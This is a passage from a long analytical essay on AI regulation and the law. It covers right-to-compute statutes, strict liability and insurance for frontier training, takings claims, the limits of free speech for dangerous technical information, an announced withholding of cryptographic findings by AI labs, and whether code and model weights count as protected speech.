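Because the Act is an ordinary statute, it can give Montanans claims against cities and state agencies but cannot protect them from later state laws. The legislature tried to get around this limit by finding that the state constitution's clauses on property and expression already "embody the notion" of a right to compute, but courts decide what the constitution means and may disagree. A federal ban would override the Act.

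### What other states did

New Hampshire considered a real immunity in CACR 6, a proposed amendment to the state constitution which said that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025) records that a House committee voted 17–0 against it in November 2025 and the full House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026.

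HB 1124, a bill modeled on Montana's statute, based the right on privacy as well as property and expression. The House passed it in March 2026, but according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), it went to interim study and did not become law.

An Ohio House committee approved an amended version of the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* in June 2026, but the full House had not passed it by August. The bill covers developing and deploying AI as well as owning and using it. It would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly exempts the legislature. It would therefore mainly determine which level of government may regulate these activities, since the legislature could still ban any of them. South Carolina's version, introduced in January, was still in committee in March.

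Many of these bills share a source. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for conservative legislators, adopted a text nearly identical to Montana's in August 2025. ALEC likes this approach because it moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) adds that a clear presumption in favor of computing reduces the uncertainty that can drive investment away. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) warns that expansive regulation would raise compliance costs and widen the gap between people with and without advanced AI tools.

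*Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, contains the fullest defense. They want the law to target harmful conduct and leave computing capacity alone, and they imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. They think California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models, moved toward such restrictions, though they grant that it was meant to reach only the largest developers. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

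Their principle works well for fraud, which the state can punish afterward. It works less well if the training itself is dangerous, because the amount of computing is one of the few things a regulator can know about a model before it exists. A rule could protect the family's server by exempting small machines, without exempting the largest data centers.

Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* say that these laws could in practice mainly benefit large corporations, by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Montana's definitions partly support this claim, because they don't distinguish between a laptop and a data center. But supporters can fairly reply that small firms find it harder than large ones to pay for lawyers and compliance staff.

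### Strict liability as the price of permission

A government can let a business do something dangerous and make it pay for the consequences. American courts apply *strict liability* to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, so a company that uses dynamite must pay for any damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

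Frontier training plausibly meets both conditions, if the worries about it are right. Few companies do it, and developers often say that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Ordinary chatbot use is much too common to qualify. In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

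Strict liability ought to appeal to anyone persuaded by Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. A laboratory usually knows more about its model than any regulator does, and it has a reason to use that knowledge if it expects to pay for all the harm the model causes. Strict liability also gives the laboratory a reason to consider whether the project is worth doing at all, while negligence only requires it to consider whether it is being careful enough.

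### The firm that cannot pay

All this assumes that the company can pay. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed what happens when a person or firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it lacks the assets to pay what a court could order.

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion plans a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. (At $10 million per life, somewhat less than American agencies use, that is 100,000 deaths.) The firm can lose no more than it has, so

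expected damage = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

firm's expected liability = 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million

If the project would earn $100 million, the firm gains $99 million on average by going ahead, while society as a whole loses $900 million. The firm would still profit on average until the chance of disaster reached 10%, when the expected damage would be $100 billion.

The firm also has little reason to be careful. Suppose a $50 million safety program would cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The program would prevent $900 million of expected damage but reduce the firm's own expected losses by only $900,000, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. A negligence rule wouldn't help, because the program would still cost more than the firm's expected loss from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything.

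Some AI companies are worth hundreds of times as much as this firm, which makes the problem smaller for them. But a large company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

Mandatory insurance would solve the problem in principle. If the firm had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the safety program and $100 million with it, so the firm would want the program. But the program and the premium together would cost $150 million, more than the project would earn, so the firm would drop the project. This is the right result, and it doesn't require an official to judge the project's merits.

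No insurer could sell this policy. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had only about $700 billion of capital between them in 2024, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. Insurers also price risks from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. Requiring, say, $10 billion of cover would be feasible and would give an insurer a reason to inspect the laboratory, but the firm would pay for only about 1% of the expected damage.

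Weil suggests addressing this with punitive damages for smaller accidents. If a model causes a modest loss in a way that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster, the court would make the developer pay for risking that disaster as well as for the harm it did. This would give developers a reason to be careful while they still exist to be sued. But it only works if small accidents come before large ones.

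Nuclear power faced the same problem in the 1950s, when American companies would not build reactors without protection from unlimited liability. Congress capped their liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today the owner of a large nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Shared liability gives operators a good reason to worry about each other's safety, and rival AI laboratories would benefit from a similar incentive.

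Victims depend on Congress to compensate them for losses above the cap. People living near planned reactors argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process, but in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) the Supreme Court treated it as ordinary economic regulation and upheld it. The deference that allows legislatures to restrict a dangerous business therefore also allows them to limit its liability to victims.

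Removing the cap on liability does not ensure that a company can pay for the damage it causes. Japan set no limit on the liability of Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, but required only 120 billion yen of financial cover for the site. Compensation after the 2011 accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and Tepco survived only because the government advanced it the money. Both countries also license and inspect reactors, since liability alone would not keep them safe.

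### Closing a dangerous business

The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A laboratory ordered to stop a training run might argue that the order takes its property.

Peter Mugler made a similar argument about the brewery he built in Kansas in 1877, when brewing was legal. A few years later the state prohibited brewing, and the building, worth $10,000 as a brewery, was worth no more than $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing. It reasoned that a state does not take property when it bans a use it considers harmful to public health, safety or morals, because the owner keeps the property and can use it for other things. In 1915 the Court applied the same reasoning to a Los Angeles brickyard, whose owner said a ban on brickmaking had cut the land's value from $800,000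 to $60,000.

Later decisions gave owners more protection. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), the Court said that a regulation that goes too far is a taking. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have usually weighed the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must pay if a rule destroys all of the economic value of a piece of land, unless existing principles of property or nuisance law already ruled out the use. The Court worried that a legislature could otherwise avoid paying by labeling any use it opposed as harmful.

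*Lucas* gives an example close to the AI case. The Court said that if a nuclear plant turns out to sit on an earthquake fault, the government may order its removal without compensating the owner, even though this destroys the land's only productive use. The owner never had a right to run a reactor there, although nobody knew this when the plant was built. The Court also said that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation of commerce might make their property worthless. Chips are personal property, and so are model weights if they count as property at all.

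The laboratory in the earlier example, which had spent $200 million preparing a run, would therefore probably lose. Its chips would keep most of their value because it could use them for safer work or sell them. It could also hardly claim that a ban was unforeseeable, having entered a field where people openly discuss bans. Its case would be stronger if officials had approved the run in advance and then changed their minds without new evidence.

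The government would have to pay if it seized a developer's chips for its own project. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal program could not take part of a farmer's raisin crop without paying for it, even though raisins are personal property and the government could have limited their sale.

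## Free expression and technical information that helps cause mass harm

A developer who cannot defeat a regulation by appealing to property rights may still appeal to freedom of expression. Philosophers have mostly defended that freedom with opinions in mind, such as those expressed in sermons and political speeches. It is less obvious that their arguments apply to the technical information that AI research also produces.

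Suppose a chemist discovers a cheap way to kill a very large number of people and posts accurate instructions online, without urging anyone to use them. In 2011 Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for this sort of danger, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

### Mill's corn dealer

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish anyone who says so to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. He thought the newspaper could also do harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, he believed the law should allow even harmful speech if people have time to discuss it before the harm occurs, because open argument is the best way to find out what is true.

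Readers can think about the chemist's post for as long as they like, so it seems more like the newspaper than the speech to the mob. Time helps protect the corn dealer because somebody can reply that corn dealers do not starve the poor, but nobody can refute instructions that work. Critics might talk some readers out of using them, though a reader who has already decided to kill needs only the instructions.

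Mill's discussion of poisons, later in the same book, is a better guide to what he might have thought of the chemist. He thought the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Since poison also has innocent uses, he preferred to make sellers record each buyer's name, address and stated purpose. A similar register might work for dangerous knowledge that has good uses. But a register deters killers mainly by making them easier to catch, and catching them would come too late if their first crime killed a million people.

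### Giving reasons and giving means

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), Scanlon tried to protect speech more firmly than Mill had. What he called the Millian Principle does not list protected acts. It rules out certain justifications for restricting expression, namely appeals to

- harm to people that consists in their coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone expressed
- harm from later actions, if the expression contributed to them merely by leading people to believe that they were worth performing

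Scanlon argued that autonomous people must decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting, so they could not accept a government with the authority to shield them from bad arguments.

The principle does not protect Scanlon's misanthropic inventor, who finds a very simple way to make nerve gas at home and wants to hand out the recipe or broadcast it on television. Scanlon thought the law could stop him because he gives people the means to commit a crime, whereas an agitator gives them what they take to be reasons for one. A listener who acts on those reasons has judged them to be good enough, and that judgment supersedes the agitator's contribution to the crime. A thief's judgment does not supersede the contribution of an accomplice who supplies the combination of a safe.

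*Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, discusses whether the line between giving reasons and giving means holds up even for bank robbery. Telling a robber that a certain bank has lax security seems to give both a reason to rob it and a means of doing so. One way to handle such cases is to imagine a listener who has already decided to rob the bank. Hearing that robbery is justified would not improve this listener's chances of success, but hearing that the alarm is broken would. The government may then restrict the remark because of the practical help it gives, but not because it makes robbery more tempting. By this test, the chemist's post consists almost entirely of means.

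Technical information can help people cause mass harm, but that doesn't automatically allow the government to suppress it. Even chemistry textbooks give people the means to do harm, and on Scanlon's theory a government that acts within the Millian Principle must still weigh the value of the expression against other social goods.

Scanlon later gave up the foundation of this theory. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (Scanlon, 2011), he agrees that the Millian Principle is too restrictive, because it would undermine legitimate laws against false advertising, which harms people by giving them false beliefs. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (Scanlon, 2011), he asks, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He now bases freedom of expression on the interests people have as participants, audiences and third parties. The right limits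 government power as needed to protect those interests, given how governments are likely to use that power.

On this revised view, the distinction between reasons and means does not settle the chemist's case. She has an interest in announcing her discovery, and readers have an interest in learning about it, but these interests hardly require working instructions, and third parties have an overwhelming interest in staying alive. The case also depends on what else a government would do with the power to suppress her post, which would threaten little other speech if it covered only working methods of mass killing but could threaten a great deal if it covered "dangerous science".

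### Thinkers, voters and listeners

The theory most favorable to the chemist comes from Shiffrin (2011), a philosopher and law professor who holds that freedom of speech protects the free development and operation of people's minds. People need speech to work out what they think, learn true things about the world, and make themselves known to others. Technical instructions therefore count as speech as fully as poems and party manifestos do. Lies do not have this status because the theory values sincere communication, so, oddly, a hoax recipe has a weaker claim to protection than one that works.

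Scanlon doubts that this theory can show where protection ends. Even orders to criminal accomplices convey the contents of the speaker's mind, so this feature is too general to help much in deciding which speech a government may restrict.

Shiffrin's earlier work suggests a limit. In *Speech, Death, and Double Effect* (Shiffrin, 2003), she argues that society can realize the value of free speech only if the law does not hold speakers responsible for the *persuasive* impact of what they say. Instructions can cause harm without persuading anyone. So one can accept that the chemist's post is fully speech, and that restricting it requires a strong justification, while still thinking that preventing a massacre is a sufficient justification.

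Democratic theories of free expression base its protection on what citizens need in order to govern themselves. Voters deciding whether to pay for defenses against a chemical attack need to know that an attack would be easy, but they do not need to know how to carry one out. These theories therefore give little weight to instructions as such, although they protect political arguments that rely on technical facts. Scanlon thinks the theories are too narrow, because people also have reasons to communicate about art, religion and science that have nothing to do with legislation.

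Theories based on listeners' interests can support or oppose protecting technical instructions. Some hold that a government insults its citizens when it decides which arguments they may hear. This protects attempts to persuade, and the chemist isn't trying to persuade anyone. Others stress how much people learn from one another. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz suggested that, if we had to choose, we would rather hear everybody else's views on a question than give our own. On this view, technical instructions count fully as speech, and they are often more useful than opinions. But listeners are also potential victims, and they can't benefit from what they learn if another reader uses the instructions to kill them.

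### The duty not to help

Jeffrey Howard, a political theorist at University College London, defends a duty not to preach violence in *Dangerous Speech* (Howard, 2019) and summarizes his view in *Should we ban dangerous speech?* (Howard, 2018). He complains that philosophers have written a great deal about whether people have a right to preach violence and very little about whether they have a duty not to. He finds it obvious that, unless we have a compelling reason, we owe it to innocent people not to say things that risk inspiring others to harm them.

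Howard writes mainly about speech that inspires violence, such as racist propaganda, but the case for a duty is at least as strong when speech enables violence. Like a propagandist, the chemist can say that the killer made his own choice, but she also gave him the ability to act on it. She might have a compelling reason to speak, such as warning people about the danger, but she would then have to explain why a warning without the instructions was not enough.

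Howard treats whether the state should enforce such a duty as a separate question. If the chemist has no moral right to publish, a trustworthy government would not wrong her by stopping her. But giving her a legal right to publish might still be wise, because real governments make mistakes and abuse their powers. *Setting Fire to Reason* (Howard, 2026) likewise holds that moral duties limit free speech, but that how to turn those limits into law depends on the particular regulation and the risk of abuse.

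People who oppose bans on dangerous speech usually recommend arguing back. *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* (Howard, 2019) argues that all citizens have a duty to do this, based on the duty to rescue others from danger. Arguing back is not much use against technical instructions that work, but the duty to rescue could require other kinds of help, such as developing an antidote or repairing whatever the instructions could be used to attack.

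### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the federal government asked a court to stop a small political magazine in Wisconsin from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources and interviews. He and his editors opposed nuclear weapons and wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing a proper public debate.

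Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a huge industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He acknowledged that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but he considered wrongly allowing it the worse mistake because it might contribute to a nuclear war, which would take people's lives and their right to publish with them.

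In September, while the appeal was still pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

Critics of censorship can draw several arguments from the case. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. During the case, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because the government had declassified them by mistake. The lawsuit also made the article famous. Bostrom calls this danger an *attention hazard*, because drawing attention to information can help people who would otherwise have overlooked it.

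Warren was also too quick to dismiss the public's need for technical details. Critics need examples to show that officials classify harmless information, and they need facts about how a weapon works to question whether it is safe to store. They could show the details to independent experts and publish only the experts' verdict. This works if the experts are independent, but many of the people who understood hydrogen bombs in 1979 had worked on the government's program.

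Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, but this does not prove that the danger was imaginary. The article explained a principle, and a country that wanted to use it still needed an atomic bomb, rare materials and a large workforce, whereas the chemist's readers would need none of these. The case is good evidence that governments exaggerate the danger of publication, but weak evidence about instructions that one person could follow.

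### The murder manual

In March 1993 a hired killer named James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press, and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial, and agreed to stop selling the book.

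To get an early ruling, Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the sake of argument, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. Hardly any scientific journal would concede that, so the case threatens science much less than it may seem to. Shiffrin thinks the court held the publisher responsible for specific information that aided an active murder plan. That would distinguish the case from advocacy of crime, which the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* test protects unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

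Congress has passed a narrower rule, which makes it a crime to teach someone how to make or use a bomb or weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use the teaching for a federal crime of violence. *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a blog post by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, quotes the law. The Fourth Circuit upheld the ban by two votes to one, in an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The majority reasoned that a teacher who knows about the planned crime is facilitating it, whether or not the teacher wants it to happen.

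Neither of these precedents clearly covers the chemist, who intends no crime and knows nothing about any particular reader. They would not usually cover an AI company either, if its model answers a stranger's question and nobody at the company knows what the stranger is planning.

*Crime-Facilitating Speech* (Volokh, 2004) asks whether there should be a general First Amendment exception for information that helps people commit crimes, a question which the Supreme Court had never squarely confronted. According to the summary in CITP's *Recommended Reading*, Volokh would allow such speech except when

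- the speaker shares it with only a handful of listeners, knowing that they will probably use it to break the law or avoid being punished
- it has virtually no noncriminal uses
- it facilitates extraordinarily serious harms, such as nuclear or biological attacks

The exception for extraordinary harm would cover the chemist whatever her intentions. It would also cover a doctor whose method for curing a disease could easily be used to cause a plague, because Volokh applies the exception even to speech with valuable lawful uses. Restricting such speech is a serious loss, though it seems justified when one reader could kill millions.

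Officials would then have an incentive to call more and more things extraordinarily serious. This worry is reasonable, because governments have used bans on dangerous sedition to suppress legitimate protest against wars. A legislature could reduce the risk by limiting the exception to working methods, not theories or warnings, and by requiring the government to convince a court in each case. It could also leave some harmful information unrestricted, to allow for officials' mistakes.

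A mistaken restriction is usually easier to correct than a mistaken publication, because a journal can print a suppressed paper later but nobody can withdraw instructions that thousands of people have copied. Warren relied on a similar asymmetry. But a censor can make this argument about almost any paper by imagining a bad enough disaster, so the argument needs some evidence that the disaster could happen.

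### When a method is also a finding

Scanlon's line between reasons and means is hardest to draw in science, because scientists are supposed to explain their methods so that others can repeat the work. The biologists who made bird flu spread between ferrets thought their results gave governments a reason to prepare for a pandemic. But the details that would let another laboratory check the result could also help someone misuse it.

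Editors can often publish a finding and share the method only with people who need it, which is roughly what the American advisory board first wanted for the flu papers. This helps with what Bostrom calls a *data hazard*, where the danger is in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a virus. It helps less with an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Once the world learned in 1945 that atomic bombs worked, other governments knew, without any technical details, that a bomb program could succeed.

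### Withholding an attack on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards against helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

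A broken cipher does not kill people the way nerve gas does, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. But hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on cryptography, so a method for breaking it could do enormous damage. In Scanlon's terms, the method is a means of causing harm, while the news that the weaknesses exist is a reason to replace vulnerable systems.

Security researchers often object to secrecy because defenders need technical facts as much as attackers do. That objection is weaker than usual here because the findings do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Engineers can switch to those standards without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If no replacement existed, defenders would need to study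 the weaknesses to design one, and withholding the method would be much harder to justify.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publication helped researchers and gave criminals very little. The companies' different treatment of the December findings fits Howard's approach, which suggests that the duty to withhold depends on the harm publication would enable.

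Secrecy still has drawbacks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when an attack on a scheme like HAWK runs in a few hours, its discoverers can release the code so anyone can check that it works. Outsiders can't check the December findings this way. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the announcement. A fuller explanation might have calmed people, but it might also have helped attackers. The announcement itself was something of an idea hazard, since every other laboratory learned from it that there was something to find.

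The arrangement also leaves two companies and a government with knowledge no one else has. An intelligence agency can exploit a weakness as well as fix it, so the public has reason to want independent oversight of how the government uses the information.

The companies do not claim that secrecy will last. They point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and two teams have already found weaknesses independently. More discoveries would mean more people deciding whether to publish. Suppose 20 teams find the same method, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

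1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. A team that is unsure should therefore give some weight to other teams' decisions to hold back, and consult them before publishing. But it need not defer to them forever, since they could be too cautious or have their own interests in secrecy.

As far as the statement shows, the companies withheld their methods voluntarily, so the case does not test what a government could forbid. A harder case would be a university team that found the same weaknesses and wanted to publish everything immediately. On Howard's view, the team would have a duty to wait while hospitals and banks were still exposed. Once they had switched encryption, publication would endanger far fewer people and cryptographers could learn a good deal from the methods, although anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might still be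 able to read them.

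## Whether code and model weights are protected speech in American law

If the government forbade a university team to publish a working program that attacks the internet's cryptography, an American court would have to decide whether the First Amendment covers computer code and, if it does, how strong the government's reasons need to be. Courts first faced these questions in the 1990s, also in disputes over cryptography, and people who want to release model weights freely now rely on the answers.

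### Encryption programs in court

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. Federal export rules grouped encryption software with weapons, and the State Department told him he needed a license to share the program or the academic paper describing it. After he sued, the department said its rules did not restrict the paper.

Bernstein won in the trial court and again, in May 1999, in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote the majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* for a panel that split two to one. The decision depended on the difference between source code, which programmers write in a language people can read, and object code, the ones and zeros that a compiler produces from it for a machine to run. The majority held that source code was expressive as cryptographers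 used it, because it let them state ideas precisely and check one another's work, even though the code could also encrypt messages. The majority expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a building tool.

The opinion has no legal force because Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it after the circuit's judges voted in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. This did not mean that the judges thought it was wrong, and the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, says that the government settled and let Bernstein post his code, while Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, say that the case became moot when the government changed its encryption rules. The slogan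 "code is speech" became popular in Silicon Valley on the basis of this opinion, although the opinion does not make that claim.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It said that what a program does matters only when a court decides whether a restriction is justified. It sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the export rules Junger challenged were valid.

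The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that everything communicates information about itself well. Handing somebody a new padlock is the best way to explain it, and kicking people in the shins teaches them a lot about being kicked in the shins. If communicating such information were enough to earn protection, the First Amendment would cover all conduct.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit tied First Amendment protection for code to whom the programmer was addressing. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios sued him under a federal copyright law. The court said that commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, but that what a program communicates to an ordinary user sometimes is. It also said that the First Amendment covers code one programmer shows to another, whether source code or object code. Corley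 still lost because the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, which targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than anything readers might learn from it.

### The printable gun

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns. One of its designs, the Liberator, is a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company, and in November the state made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The company and a gun-rights group sued. After a long dispute over whether a Texas or a New Jersey court should hear the case, the Third Circuit ruled against them on February 12, 2026.

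Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that courts may not assume it does. Anyone who invokes the amendment must show that the law burdens a use of the code that involves communicating ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, is not covered. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use, while ransomware does its damage without communicating anything.

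Defense Distributed also argued that its files were speech simply because they contained information. It cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped pharmacies from selling prescription records to drug marketers. Krause replied that the Court had objected to the state's attempt to suppress marketing, and had not decided that the records were speech. This is correct, but the Court did say there was "a strong argument" that they were, which may help anyone who regards model weights as data. Krause found a closer parallel in aeronautical charts, which another court had likened to a compass, a product, rather than to a book about mushrooms, which is expression.

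To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, a court should now consider

1. its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code
2. how people use it in context
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom
4. its purpose or purposes
5. what, if anything, it communicates

Krause did not apply this test to the gun files, because the company's complaint said too little about them. It listed file types without explaining which ones could program a printer or what ideas they conveyed. Some were text files about federal gun laws, which the New Jersey statute doesn't restrict. The company had declined the trial court's offer to let it add details. So the Third Circuit did not hold that gun files are unprotected, and it did not decide how strictly to review the statute. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026)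 reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, even though Defense Distributed lost.

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. They argue that the Third Circuit considered function too early. They say, as *Junger* did, that the First Amendment covers code that communicates something, and that the code's function matters only when the government tries to justify a restriction. They point out that courts examine incitement and threats as speech before allowing the government to punish them. They also complain that programmers now have to supply expert detail before they can gather any evidence. They note that a federal court in Florida adopted the five considerations within two weeks and denied temporary relief for lack of such detail.

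The order of the questions determines which side must make its case first. If *Junger* is right, a state must defend any restriction on sharing source code, whereas in the Third Circuit the programmer must first show that the code communicates. It is not unreasonable to ask this of an AI company, which knows its own technology far better than a judge does.

The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey initially chose not to respond. The Court requested a response on September 24, and New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25. At the start of December, the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. The petition also asks whether New Jersey's courts should have sent the case back to Texas, so the justices could hear it without addressing whether code is protected speech.

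### A paper, a script, a model and its answers

The Third Circuit's test was written for gun files, but its five considerations apply to AI roughly as follows:

| | Research paper | Training code | Model weights | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Prose and equations | Readable source code, often in Python | Billions of numbers that people can't read directly | Text, images, or commands to other software |
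| Use | People read and criticize it | Programmers study it, change it and run it | People load the weights onto chips and run the model; a few researchers study them | People read the outputs, or software acts on them |
| Who communicates with whom | Researchers with readers | Programmers with each other and with machines | Mostly developers with machines | Disputed, since there may be no human speaker |
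| Purpose | To explain | To explain and to train a model | To make a model work | To answer a question or do a task |
| What it communicates | A method or finding | How the training works | Little that a reader could understand, though perhaps the developer's choice of data | Whatever the words mean, even if nobody believes them |

A research paper is an easy case because the First Amendment covers it without any special test for code. The government would have trouble restricting even Bernstein's paper.

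Training code resembles Snuffle, since programmers publish it so that others can learn from and improve it. But the Third Circuit's test applies to the particular use that a law burdens. A company that runs a training script in its own data center is giving commands to a machine, which the Second Circuit said is never speech. A law against very large training runs would restrict running the script but not publishing it. *Bernstein* and *Junger* therefore offer little help to a developer who wants to train a model rather than explain how to train one.

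Weights have the weakest claim to First Amendment coverage on nearly every consideration, but how they are used still matters. A researcher who sends a small model to a colleague so they can work out how it represents grammar is communicating with another expert, and has a better claim to coverage than a company that posts a large model for millions of people to run.

### Weights as instructions or as a compilation

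Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that there is no general right to distribute weights because they mainly tell machines what to do. Anybody who knows a little Python can follow the source code for a toy model, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the list of numbers that training produces. Rozenshtein accepts that no sharp line separates speech from function, but thinks weights fall well on the functional side.

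Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and the First Amendment would then cover the protest, though an important enough safety rule could still prevail. People may also have a right to *use* models, just as they have a right to play video games even though they don't read the games' object code. But he replies that most users reach a model through a company's servers and do not need its weights. That is less convincing for people who want a model that no company can monitor, alter or switch off.

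In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein and fellow law professors Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that a training process, rather than a human, produces the weights. The developer has almost no idea what any individual number contributes.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that model weights are data rather than instructions. Computer scientists distinguish algorithms, which tell a machine what to do, from the data they work on. The weights of a language model encode a huge body of human writing that the developer selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling and curating other people's speech is expressive, even when a social media company uses algorithms to do it. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development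 or release of language models should face strict scrutiny.

Paradis has a good answer to the objection that model weights are unreadable numbers. Nobody can read the pits on a CD either, but the government can't ban a song because it is stored on one. The choice of training data can also express a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. China's government acts on this by reviewing training data and testing models' answers for political acceptability, and developers there keep lists of sensitive terms such as "Winnie the Pooh".

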